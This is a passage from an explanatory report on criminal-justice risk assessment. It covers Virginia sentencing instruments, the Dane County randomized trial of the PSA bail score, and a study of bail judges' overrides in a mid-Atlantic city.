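The comparison at the cutoff cannot show whether low-risk defendants got shorter sentences or higher-risk defendants got longer ones. A 6-point gap could come from a 6-point decrease for defendants below the cutoff, a 6-point increase for those above it, or some of each.

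Suppose judges sentence 100 low-risk defendants and 100 others. Without the instrument, they would divert 40 of the low-risk group and 20 of the others. With it, they divert 44 and 16. The instrument has changed at least eight decisions and widened the gap between the groups, but the total diverted is still 60.

In Virginia, judges became more lenient toward people whose low-risk box was checked and less lenient toward people whose box was empty, although the form recommended nothing new for the second group. Judges may have read the empty box as a warning, and may also have worried about having to defend probation for someone the state had not classified as low-risk.

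In Kentucky, judges did not become harsher toward high-risk defendants when the legislature recommended release for everyone else. One possible reason is that Kentucky judges had been hearing risk levels for years, so they learned nothing new about those defendants from the lack of a recommendation. In most of Virginia, judges got the recommendation box and their first formal risk scores at the same time, so they may have learned something new from an unchecked box.

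Moving punishment from low-risk to high-risk people should still have reduced crime if the instrument gave judges useful information. But it was not very accurate, with the appendix reporting a figure of 0.579 on the scale where 0.5 is a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, and it reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures partly to how similar the defendants were, since only people with a nonviolent felony and no violent record were eligible.

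The instrument's influence also faded. In the working paper, the jump in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and too small to distinguish from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Judges may have paid attention at first because the form was new and the commission was training people to use it, or they may have tried it and decided it didn't help. Still, they responded to it for a while, whereas Pennsylvania's judges largely ignored their state's sentencing tool.

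### Lower sentences from a form that could only raise them

The sex offense instrument had an even less expected effect. The working paper found that after July 2001, incarceration of people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points relative to other defendants, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. The instrument did have the effect the state intended at the first cutoff, where the upper limit rises by 50 percent. Defendants just above that cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer.

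In a separate article on this instrument, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences rose for sexual assault and fell for rape. One reason may be that the commission also began using the risk score to calculate the recommended sentence itself for sexual assault, whereas the score affected only the upper limit for rape.

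The form did not newly allow judges to be lenient in rape cases, so the fall in sentences requires another explanation. The form ranks offenders but doesn't show how many reoffend, so it is less likely to have taught judges that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. The researchers prefer the explanation that a low score protects a judge from blame for a shorter sentence. Several Virginia judges suggested this to them, and it resembles Albright's account of Kentucky.

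This explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that judges simply wanted to follow instructions, since the form never recommended a shorter sentence. But interviews with judges are limited evidence of their colleagues' motives, and there are few rape cases.

### Leniency toward young defendants

Age counts heavily in the nonviolent instrument. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. As a result, defendants under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to be rated low-risk than older defendants with the same recommended sentence.

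Judges gave defendants under 23 sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, according to the published appendix. This estimate adjusts for the judge and several other characteristics. Judges were also more lenient toward women, whose sentences were about 12 percent shorter, and unemployed people, whose sentences were about 7 percent shorter.

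In the working paper, young defendants were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. This was true whether or not the box was checked.

The instrument nevertheless led to harsher sentencing of young defendants relative to older ones. Relative to older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points after July 2002, and their sentences lengthened by about 12 percent. Judges partly accepted young defendants' higher risk scores but continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

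### Is the leniency a mistake?

If sentencing were meant only to prevent crime by incarcerating the people most likely to commit it, this leniency toward young people would be an error. They reoffend more often, and Virginia's judges were releasing some of them while incarcerating older people with lower scores.

But sentences also depend on blame, and youth can reduce it. Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by friends, and many stop committing crimes as they grow up. American law has long reflected this. Every state has a separate justice system for minors, and some states require or allow gentler treatment for offenders in their early twenties.

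On the view that blame sets the limits of a sentence and risk matters only within them, a judge can fully accept the risk score and still give a 20-year-old a shorter sentence, because a young person is less to blame and so has a lower upper limit.

The records don't directly show which judges gave young people shorter sentences because they thought them less to blame. A judge who wrongly believed that young people were less likely to reoffend would give the same sentences. Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for their own risk score, which used exact age and more of the criminal record, and the difference for young defendants barely changed. Judges therefore probably weren't using this extra information to identify young people who were safer than their official scores suggested, but they could still have been mistaken about the risk posed by young people in general.

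Judges' reactions to the form are better evidence. If ignorance of young people's risk had caused the leniency, judges who trusted the form should have stopped being lenient. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that the judges whose decisions changed most at the low-risk cutoff still protected young defendants from most of the effect of their high scores. The published abstract says that judges' departures from the recommendations suggest "alternative objectives."

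If that is right, earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict crime. A researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk will count every lenient sentence for a high-risk 20-year-old as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to lock up young people affects bail decisions. That reluctance is harder to justify in bail, because blame is not part of the decision.

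The instrument can also make it harder for judges to show young defendants the leniency they intend. Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin examine this problem in a paper summarized by Giving Compass, an online publication. A judge sentencing a young woman learns that she is "high risk" but may know little about how the instrument reached that result. If most of her points came from her age, the judge may lengthen her sentence because of her youth, which would otherwise have shortened it.

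One defendant might miss the cutoff because of his age and another because he has been incarcerated five times. Most people would blame the second man more, but the box on both cover sheets is empty, so a judge would have to check the worksheets to see where the points came from. The commission could print the points for age on the cover sheet. Judges could then decide how much weight to give a defendant's youth, and the prediction would be as accurate as before.

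### If judges had always followed the form

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. According to the published abstract, incarceration would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences. The size of both effects depends on how "following" a recommendation is defined, because "diversion" covers several different sentences and the form gives no specific instruction for defendants above the cutoff.

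The appendix contains tests of four versions. The first two change sentences only for low-risk defendants. The other two also give everyone else the average sentence for people with the same risk score and recommended range, so that judges cannot make exceptions.

| Rule | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No incarceration for any low-risk defendant | −19 points | +12 points |
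| No incarceration for low-risk defendants facing jail; 12 months in jail for those facing prison | −7 | +8 |
| Second rule, plus average sentences for everyone else | +5 | +11 |
| First rule, plus average sentences for everyone else | −7 | +16 |
| What judges actually did | +1 | +4 |

The 5-point increase under the third rule comes partly from the averaging. If one of two similar defendants got probation and the other got 12 months, the average is six months, so the simulation counts both as incarcerated.

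The last column compares young defendants with older ones, so a disadvantage there can mean either a smaller benefit or actual harm. Under the first rule, nobody would have received a longer sentence than the judge actually gave, but young people would have gained less than older people because fewer of them were low-risk. Under the fourth rule, many young people would have been worse off. Since they made up about 27 percent of eligible defendants, the figures imply that their incarceration rate would have risen by roughly 4 percentage points while the rate for older defendants fell by 11 or 12.

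Much of the conflict between reducing incarceration and showing leniency to the young comes from removing judges' discretion over defendants above the cutoff. Virginia could have pressed judges to divert low-risk people and still let them make exceptions for young people with high scores. The working paper's single estimate, a 15-point relative increase for young defendants, came from a simulation that removed discretion both above and below the cutoff.

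Releasing more people could also have led to more crime, which these simulations do not measure. In the working paper, defendants just above the low-risk cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it. Their sentences were less than two months longer on average. Two months is about 5 percent of three years, and roughly a third of these defendants faced new charges in that time, so the extra time in custody should have prevented new charges for only about 2 people in 100. The rest of the difference could reflect deterrence or chance. When the researchers counted new convictions instead of charges, they found no significant difference.

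### How individual judges used the instrument

In the first two years, judges diverted 44 percent of the low-risk defendants for whom the form recommended diversion. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of low-risk defendants, the median judge about 40 percent, and the most lenient almost 70 percent. County rates ranged from about 15 to 72 percent, with no clear regional pattern and little relation to population density.

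Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, also found that use of the instrument varied widely in Virginia's sentencing data, even though others had praised the state as a national model. As in Kentucky, some of this variation reflects how lenient judges already were. Surveys and interviews suggest that judges also differ in how much they know and care about the instrument.

In a statewide survey cited in Stevenson and Doleac's working paper, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent risk assessment. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Thirty-eight percent said they relied primarily on judicial experience.

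Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, report that a strong majority of Virginia judges thought sentences for eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account. The low use therefore does not seem to come from a general objection to considering risk. A judge can support considering risk and still prefer their own estimate to the commission's.

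*Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) found that some judges knew the instrument's benefits and welcomed it, while others did not know what it was for or what evidence supported it. The state had been using it for more than a decade by then. A judge who doesn't know that the box identifies the lowest-risk quarter of a group may give it too much weight or too little.

Judges also need somewhere to send the people they divert. A strong majority of the judges surveyed by Monahan and colleagues described the alternatives to imprisonment in their area as inadequate at best. According to Stevenson and Doleac's summary, Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan (2019) found that judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants where the county offered an alternative such as mental health treatment. A judge who believes the score but has no treatment program to offer may choose jail,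 and the decision is recorded as an override even though the judge accepted the prediction. The lack of alternatives can explain only part of the pattern, because diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

Virginia could learn more about these decisions by requiring judges to explain why they did not divert a low-risk defendant. Most judges in the survey opposed such a rule. Kentucky's experience suggests that having to write a brief explanation might not restrain judges much, but even short answers could show whether they doubted the score, lacked treatment places, or thought the crime deserved jail.

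## Dane County: a randomized trial of the bail score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the last digit of a case number determined whether the official setting bail saw the defendant's PSA scores. This largely avoided a problem with the Kentucky and Virginia studies, which compared defendants who differed in more than whether a judge saw a score. Showing officials the scores moved their decisions modestly toward the recommendations, but had no detectable effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

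### Two scores, a flag and a recommendation

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid researchers to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). They used 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*). The foundation wanted an instrument that would work anywhere in the country without an interview with the defendant.

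Staff fill in the PSA from court and police records. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) lists most of the facts it uses: convictions for misdemeanors, felonies and violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years and before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Age and the current charge also count, but race and gender do not. Each fact carries a fixed number of points, and software converts the points into three results:

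- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest
- a flag, on or off, for an elevated risk of a new violent crime

The scoring is the same in every court, but each court uses its own decision-making framework to turn the three results into a recommendation. Dane County's framework recommends a type of bail and a level of supervision. The county sorts the bail recommendations into four tiers: a signature bond, cash bail of up to $500, cash bail of $501 to $2,500, and anything higher (Dane County Criminal Justice Council, *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations*, 2021).

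A hypothetical 30-year-old man arrested for theft has another case pending, a misdemeanor conviction for which he went to jail, and two missed court dates in the past two years. Suppose the PSA gives him a 5 on both scales and no violence flag. The City of New Orleans grid would put him at level 5, its highest. In Dane County, the framework might recommend cash bail of up to $500. The commissioner would see both scores, the recommendation and the man's record on one printout, and could ignore all of it.

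### The bail hearing

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), who work at or with the lab, describe the hearings in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. On weekday afternoons, a court official called a commissioner hears 20 to 40 cases in a courtroom attached to the jail in Madison. Each case takes three to seven minutes. The commissioner has the charges and a sworn police account of the incident, and hears from a prosecutor and a public defender.

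A defendant released on a signature bond owes a set sum only if he breaks the bond's terms, and the county rarely collects it. Wisconsin does not allow commercial bail bonds, and its procedure for holding someone without bail is so burdensome that officials consider it unusable. A commissioner who wants to keep someone in jail therefore sets cash bail that the person probably cannot pay.

A score could make little difference to many of these decisions. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one. From 2012 to 2016, before the county adopted the PSA, 72 percent of arrested people received only a signature bond.

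A score can influence a decision more when the lawyers disagree. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the public defender wanted a signature bond. Asmus, who was presiding, said, "Well, I think it's a close call." He ordered a signature bond and said he would go along with the PSA. The score may have decided that case, though Asmus might have ordered a signature bond without it.

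### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. If a case's number was even, staff printed the PSA results and gave copies to the commissioner and both lawyers. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. The clerk usually read the number aloud at the start of the hearing, so everyone could tell whether there should be a printout. Greiner and colleagues are confident that staff followed the rule in all but a handful of cases.

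The trial randomized cases rather than people, so someone arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. Before analyzing the results, the researchers checked the first year's 2,262 cases and found the two groups similar in race, gender, age, seriousness of the charge and PSA scores.

Dane County made many other changes to bail in the same period. It shortened the wait before a first hearing, reduced routine drug testing and sent text messages to remind people of court dates. These reforms applied equally to both groups in the trial, whereas a before-and-after study would have had trouble separating their effects from those of the PSA.

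The county extended the PSA to all eligible defendants in custody without waiting for the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the PSA for all of them from January 3, 2020. The researchers published their final summary four years later.

### How far decisions moved

That summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reports statistically significant but modest shifts toward the recommendations. When commissioners saw the printout, they required cash more often from people with high scores and less often from people with low scores. The summary gives figures for people with a new-crime score of 5, the same score as the hypothetical man arrested for theft.

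| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Cash bail above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without the PSA | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Seeing the printout led the commissioner to require cash bail for 13 more of every 100 people with this score. Nearly all of the increase was in bail of $500 or less.

Greiner and colleagues' interim report, which covers the first year, gives signature bond rates for every new-crime score.

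| New-crime score | With the PSA | Without the PSA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 84.5% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 86.2% | +5.8 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 79.3% | +7.7 |
| 4 | 64.7% | 71.9% | −7.2 |
| 5 | 45.5% | 55.8% | −10.3 |
| 6 | 25.0% | 41.3% | −16.3 |

The printout helped people with scores of 1 to 3 and hurt people with scores of 4 to 6. These differences were statistically significant at every score except 1. Across all scores, commissioners ordered signature bonds in 68.9 percent of cases with the PSA and 71.1 percent without it, but this difference was not significant.

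This cancellation explains most of an apparent conflict between two accounts of the trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues concluded in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020, published in the Royal Statistical Society's journal in 2023) that the PSA had "little overall impact" on decisions. They counted 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it.

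Two other differences made it harder for Imai and colleagues to detect an effect. They had only the first 12 months of cases, whereas Danser and colleagues had all 30 months. They also used only each person's first case in the study, which removed many repeat arrests. People with several recent arrests tend to have higher scores, and the largest shifts were at the top of the scale.

Imai and colleagues reported that the PSA seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky. In their counts, signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent for women and fell from 74 to 72 percent for men. They call this evidence only suggestive, and with about 200 women in each group, a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

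### Agreement with the recommendation

In a paper published in *PNAS* in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalyzed a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 first arrests. They compared each decision with the framework's recommendation, treating all amounts of cash bail as one category. Decisions went against the recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase probably lies between 2 and 10 points.

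The commissioner would have made the recommended decision in roughly two-thirds of cases without seeing the printout, so the printout did not cause most of the agreement between the decisions and the recommendations.

Agreement rose by 5.6 points even though the number of signature bonds stayed the same. In every 100 cases, the printout led to about three more signature bonds where the framework recommended one, and about three more cash bails where it recommended cash. Both changes increased agreement, but they offset each other in the total number of signature bonds.

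When commissioners departed from the framework's recommendation, they were usually more lenient. Figures the county published in 2021 show the same pattern. The framework recommended cash bail above $2,500 in 2,327 cases, and commissioners ordered it in only 495. Even if all 495 had that recommendation, commissioners overrode it at least 79 percent of the time.

### What on the printout mattered?

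One commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the great majority of hearings during the trial. He told the researchers that he began with the missed-court score and the record behind it, especially any missed dates in the past two years. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and looked at the new-crime score.

Hanson said he paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it reflected a debate about community standards more than evidence. For example, he questioned the system's definition of a violent crime, which he said covered laws that used words such as "shove" but left out firing a gun into a building. He also gave little weight to the violence flag, because he thought that a yes or no was too coarse to distinguish defendants well and that the risk of violence had less to do with whether someone would come back for the next hearing.

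When the flag was on, he nevertheless gave signature bonds to 43 percent of defendants when he had the PSA and 57 percent when he didn't. Greiner and colleagues suggest a plausible reason that is consistent with his account. People with a flag usually have long records, which the printout showed more clearly than the ordinary case file did.

This is a problem for the whole trial, because the printout contained the results of a careful search of the defendant's history as well as the scores and the recommendation. The staff who prepared it consulted several databases, and prosecutors complained that their own searches were sometimes less thorough. Some of the measured influence may therefore have come from information about an old conviction or a missed court date, and would have occurred even without the scores.

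Unlike Kentucky, which added its recommendation years after the risk levels, Dane County introduced the scores and the recommendation together. Researchers could separate their effects by giving commissioners only the record in a third of cases, the record and scores in another third, and the full printout, including the recommendation, in the rest.

Greiner and colleagues also report that the variance of cash bail amounts was about half as large with the PSA, and they call this effect strong. The finding is fragile because most people had no cash bail, while the largest amount was $1 million. Two extra million-dollar bails in the group without the PSA would have been enough to produce the whole difference.

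### No change in crime, court attendance or jail time

Danser and colleagues found no significant differences in what happened after the hearings. Police arrested or cited 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group for a new crime and 27 percent in the other group. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Hanson, who called the PSA "the best tool I have," had told the researchers that it improved his decisions and that he would be "astonished" by such a result.

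Several facts help explain why jail time did not change. Cash bail rose for some people and fell for others. Some defendants paid their bail, especially when it was small, while some with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or probation officials had asked to hold them. Judges could also change the bail later.

Danser and colleagues give two explanations, which they call their best guesses, for the lack of effect on defendants' behavior. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

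That comparison may make the PSA look worse than it is. The high-scoring people whom commissioners chose to release on easy terms may have been the most reliable of the high scorers, and they may also have received closer supervision. The true difference in risk between high and low scorers could then be larger than the difference in the court's records.

The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. A federal court in Texas reached a similar view in *O'Donnell v. Harris County* (2017). APPR's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021) quotes the court's finding that requiring money did not improve court attendance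 or reduce crime before trial.

If the 5 percent estimate is right, a perfect risk score would have made little difference either. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their 1,891 cases as around 40 percent of the trial, which suggests a total of about 4,700, or 2,350 in each group. If the printout changed the type of bail in 6 percent of cases, it changed about 140 decisions per group. If 5 percent of those defendants responded to bail, about seven people would have behaved differently. Some of them would have received more lenient bail and others stricter bail, so the effects would partly cancel out.

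A trial of this size could not detect a change of seven people out of 2,350, or 0.3 percentage points. By a simple calculation, the margin of error on the difference in new arrests is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The result rules out a large improvement in public safety, but it does not show whether the scores helped the people whose bail they lowered or harmed those whose bail they raised.

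### Did the PSA make decisions more accurate?

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to measure whether the commissioner gave cash bail to the right people, which the trial's main outcomes do not measure directly. They compared each decision with what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. They count a signature bond as an error if the defendant then commits a new crime, and cash bail as an error, called a false positive, if the defendant would not have committed one on a signature bond.

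Nobody can count the second type of error directly because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment still allows a comparison of the two groups. Imai and colleagues' counts from the earlier version of the data illustrate this comparison.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
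| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare the signature bonds that led to a new crime. The share was 1.1 points lower with the PSA.
2. Compare the signature bonds that led to no new crime. The share was 0.7 points higher with the PSA. Because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 0.7 points more of them received one, then 0.7 points fewer must have received needless cash bail.
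3. Add the two changes. Total errors were about 1.7 points lower with the PSA.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, because the margin of error in this simple calculation is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate method that adjusts for defendants' characteristics and also found no significant improvement. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the simple calculation suggests that a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

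The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at people for whom the framework recommended cash and people for whom it recommended a signature bond. They conclude that the commissioner did not necessarily override the recommendation in the right cases.

The method counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. Danser and colleagues' estimate implies that this would be common. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and explain that accounting for the outcomes under both decisions would require stronger assumptions.

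In the main results, the commissioner's decisions are also evaluated by whether defendants committed new crimes, but Wisconsin law allows only as much bail as is necessary to make the defendant return to court. Hanson concentrated on whether defendants would return. A decision that was sensible under the law could therefore count as an error in the study.

The method also assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. Two features of the trial cast some doubt on this. Commissioners usually mentioned the PSA when they announced their decisions, so defendants heard about it and might have reacted. And when a commissioner sent someone to pretrial services without naming a supervision level, staff used the framework's level in PSA cases and their own judgment in the others. The PSA could therefore have changed how often someone had to check in even if it didn't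 change the bail decision. Since behavior was so similar in the two groups, neither problem is likely to hide a large effect.

### If the PSA had decided alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the framework's recommendations would have performed without a human making the decisions. The trial had no group without human decision-makers, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data.

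Suppose, for example, that the commissioner departs from the framework's recommendation in 30 cases out of 100. In 20 of them, the framework recommends cash bail but the commissioner orders a signature bond. The outcomes of these cases are known, with 14 people staying out of trouble and six committing new crimes. In the other ten, the framework recommends a signature bond but the commissioner sets cash bail, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

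Following the framework would have meant 14 more needless cash bails in the first group. In the second, it would have avoided at most ten, and that many only if none of those people would have caused trouble. Overall, then, it would have led to at least four more needless cash bails than the commissioner's decisions did. The difference in total errors is less certain. The framework would have made eight more errors than the commissioner in the first group (14 minus 6) and between ten fewer and ten more in the second, so the overall difference could be anywhere from two fewer errors to 18 more.

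The real data showed a similar pattern. The PSA's recommendations alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner's decisions, with no clear reduction in new crimes by people released on signature bonds. The commissioner working without the PSA was clearly better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. The researchers tried weightings that made either error up to 100 times as bad as the other, and the recommendations were not clearly better at any of them.

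This result reflects Dane County's framework as much as the PSA. A formula that recommended cash less often would have produced fewer needless cash bails from the same scores. The result also mostly concerns one commissioner. In contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could greatly reduce crime before trial.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for cases where showing the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. This rule reduced errors by only about one per 100 cases, compared with never showing the PSA to the commissioner.

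They also tried a language model, Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. They gave it only the facts that go into each defendant's PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices, like the framework's recommendations, would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. This is now a historical result about an early model, which had less information than the commissioner, who also read the police account and heard from two lawyers.

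### One commissioner and both kinds of case

Hanson made nearly all the decisions in the trial, which included thousands of defendants. Randomization makes it reasonably certain that the printout changed Hanson's decisions, but the trial cannot show how much a printout would change the decisions of a commissioner who distrusts statistics, fears an election or pays more attention to the recommendation. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges differed enormously in how often they followed the advice they received.

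Hanson also decided cases with and without a PSA printout, often on the same afternoon. He said that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown when he had no printout, although he could not be sure because staff had access to more records. If he used those guesses in his decisions, the trial understates the PSA's influence.

If Hanson had gradually learned to do without the printout, the gap between the groups should have narrowed. In the published figures, the gap for people with a new-crime score of 5 was 10 points in the first year and 13 points over the whole trial. This compares the groups at only one score, and chance could have hidden some narrowing, but it gives no sign that the effect was disappearing. Imai and colleagues also tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found results consistent with no such effect.

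A trial that assigned whole courts or commissioners to use the PSA would avoid the problem, because commissioners in the comparison group would never see a score. It would need many more courts, since differences between commissioners could otherwise hide the effect.

### The trials in Iowa

The same team began similar trials in two Iowa counties in 2018. In Polk County, where the trial started in January, judges saw the PSA if the jail booking number was even. Linn County's trial started in July and assigned people by their permanent identification number, so someone arrested repeatedly stayed in the same group. This prevents a judge who isn't shown a returning defendant's score from remembering it from an earlier hearing, though judges still handle cases both with and without scores.

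The team planned two years of random assignment, then two years of follow-up, in each county. At the foundation's request, Griffin and colleagues published figures in December 2018, less than a year after the first trial began. They found no credible evidence that the PSA had raised or lowered incarceration, missed court dates or new crime. But they refused to endorse the figures and urged Iowa to let the trials finish.

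Too few cases had ended by then to support a conclusion. In Linn County, 234 of 607 had ended. The finished cases were also unusual, because cases with minor charges and simple facts end quickly, and a short case gives a defendant less time to miss court or be arrested again.

Danser and colleagues said in 2024 that they were checking whether their two explanations also held in other counties, and promised Dane County a report on the combined results. If money bail deters as few people elsewhere as it appears to in Dane County, better risk scores would not make it much more effective. If it deters more people in counties where the PSA also failed to reduce crime, weak scores would be the more likely explanation for the failure.

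## Bail overrides: how common and how accurate

One commissioner made most of the decisions in the Dane County trial, so it could not show how well judges in general override bail recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It estimates that about 90 percent of them chose whom to release less accurately than the city's risk assessment instrument would have, while the other 10 percent chose more accurately. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main results.

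### Deciding from a report

The city's pretrial agency began giving bail judges risk scores and release recommendations in the mid-2000s. The version in the study was used from 2016 until early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. The city developed the instrument itself and tested it on local defendants.

Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. Together they produce a recommendation:

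- release without conditions (about 25 percent of cases)
- release with telephone check-ins (11 percent)
- release with in-person check-ins (48 percent)
- detention (16 percent)

The instrument recommends detention for every defendant with a new-arrest score of 6, whatever the other score is, and for no one else. It never recommends money bail.

The judge sees the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the instrument doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. The pretrial services officer can add warnings, for instance that the defendant threatens a witness, and can advise the judge to depart from the recommendation. Judges generally use this report to decide before the hearing. The defendant then appears by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attends.

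The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, the study's term for missing court or getting arrested again. This makes their overrides easier to evaluate than those of sentencing judges, who also have other aims.

### How often judges overrode the recommendation

The study covers 37,855 first bail hearings between October 2016 and March 2020. It classifies each case by whether the defendant got out of jail before trial, regardless of what the judge ordered. A defendant given money bail therefore counts as released if they paid it and detained if they could not.

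By this definition, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. The overall rate was 18 percent because the instrument recommended release far more often than detention.

Money bail makes these figures hard to interpret. Among high-risk defendants released despite a recommendation to detain them, 82 percent had money bail. A judge may have set a high amount to keep someone in jail, but the case counts as a lenient override if the family paid it. If only release without money bail counted as an override of a recommendation to detain, the rate would be about 9 percent instead of 54.

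By contrast, the count of overrides can understate how often judges depart from recommendations to release. About a third of the defendants counted as released in line with a recommendation had to pay money bail first. Researchers in Kentucky and Dane County counted money bail as an override whether or not the defendant paid. By that standard, judges in this city overrode about 40 percent of recommendations to release.

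Some overrides also followed a pretrial services officer's advice. In 31 percent of the cases where a defendant stayed in jail despite a recommendation to release, the officer had advised the judge to depart from that recommendation.

The table lists these rates alongside Albright's figures for Kentucky and Ben-Michael and colleagues' for Dane County. The middle column measures disagreement with the recommendation, and the last measures influence.

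| Cases | Override rate | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, recommendation to release (31,992 cases) | 12% | See next row |
| Mid-Atlantic city, recommendation to detain (5,863 cases) | 54% | Release falls 14 points at the cutoff between the two recommendations |
| Kentucky, low- and moderate-risk defendants after June 2011 | 54% | Release without money bail rises 15 points |
| Dane County, 1,891 first arrests | Just over 30% | Agreement rises 5.6 points |

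The two rates of 54 percent reflect nearly opposite behavior, because Kentucky's judges were harsher than recommended and the city's judges were more lenient. The 14-point drop does not measure the effect of the recommendation alone, because the new-arrest score also rises from 5 to 6 at the same cutoff.

When Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the PSA in 2013, the change had no effect on how many people judges released, according to The Intercept.

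### Comparing each judge with the instrument

A judge may override a recommendation because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the cutoff, or because her assessment of which defendants are risky differs from the instrument's scores. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test only judges' assessments of risk, so they compared each judge with the instrument at the judge's own release rate.

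Suppose the instrument recommends releasing 85 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 75. If she releases the 75 with the lowest scores, she is stricter than the instrument but agrees with its ranking. If she releases a different 75, she improves on the ranking only if fewer of them miss court or get arrested than the 75 lowest scorers would have.

The judge will have detained some of those 75 lowest scorers, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The researchers used the court's schedule to get around it. The court runs day and night with about 60 judges in rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers checked that different judges' defendants were similar on every recorded characteristic, after adjusting for the shift and time.

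The method then works as follows:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score. Because assignment is close to random, each judge's share of this group should contain about the same proportion of people who would commit misconduct if released.
2. For each judge, find the percentage of the group that the judge releases and the misconduct rate among them. If a judge releases everyone, no outcomes are missing, and the misconduct rate is the true rate for the group.
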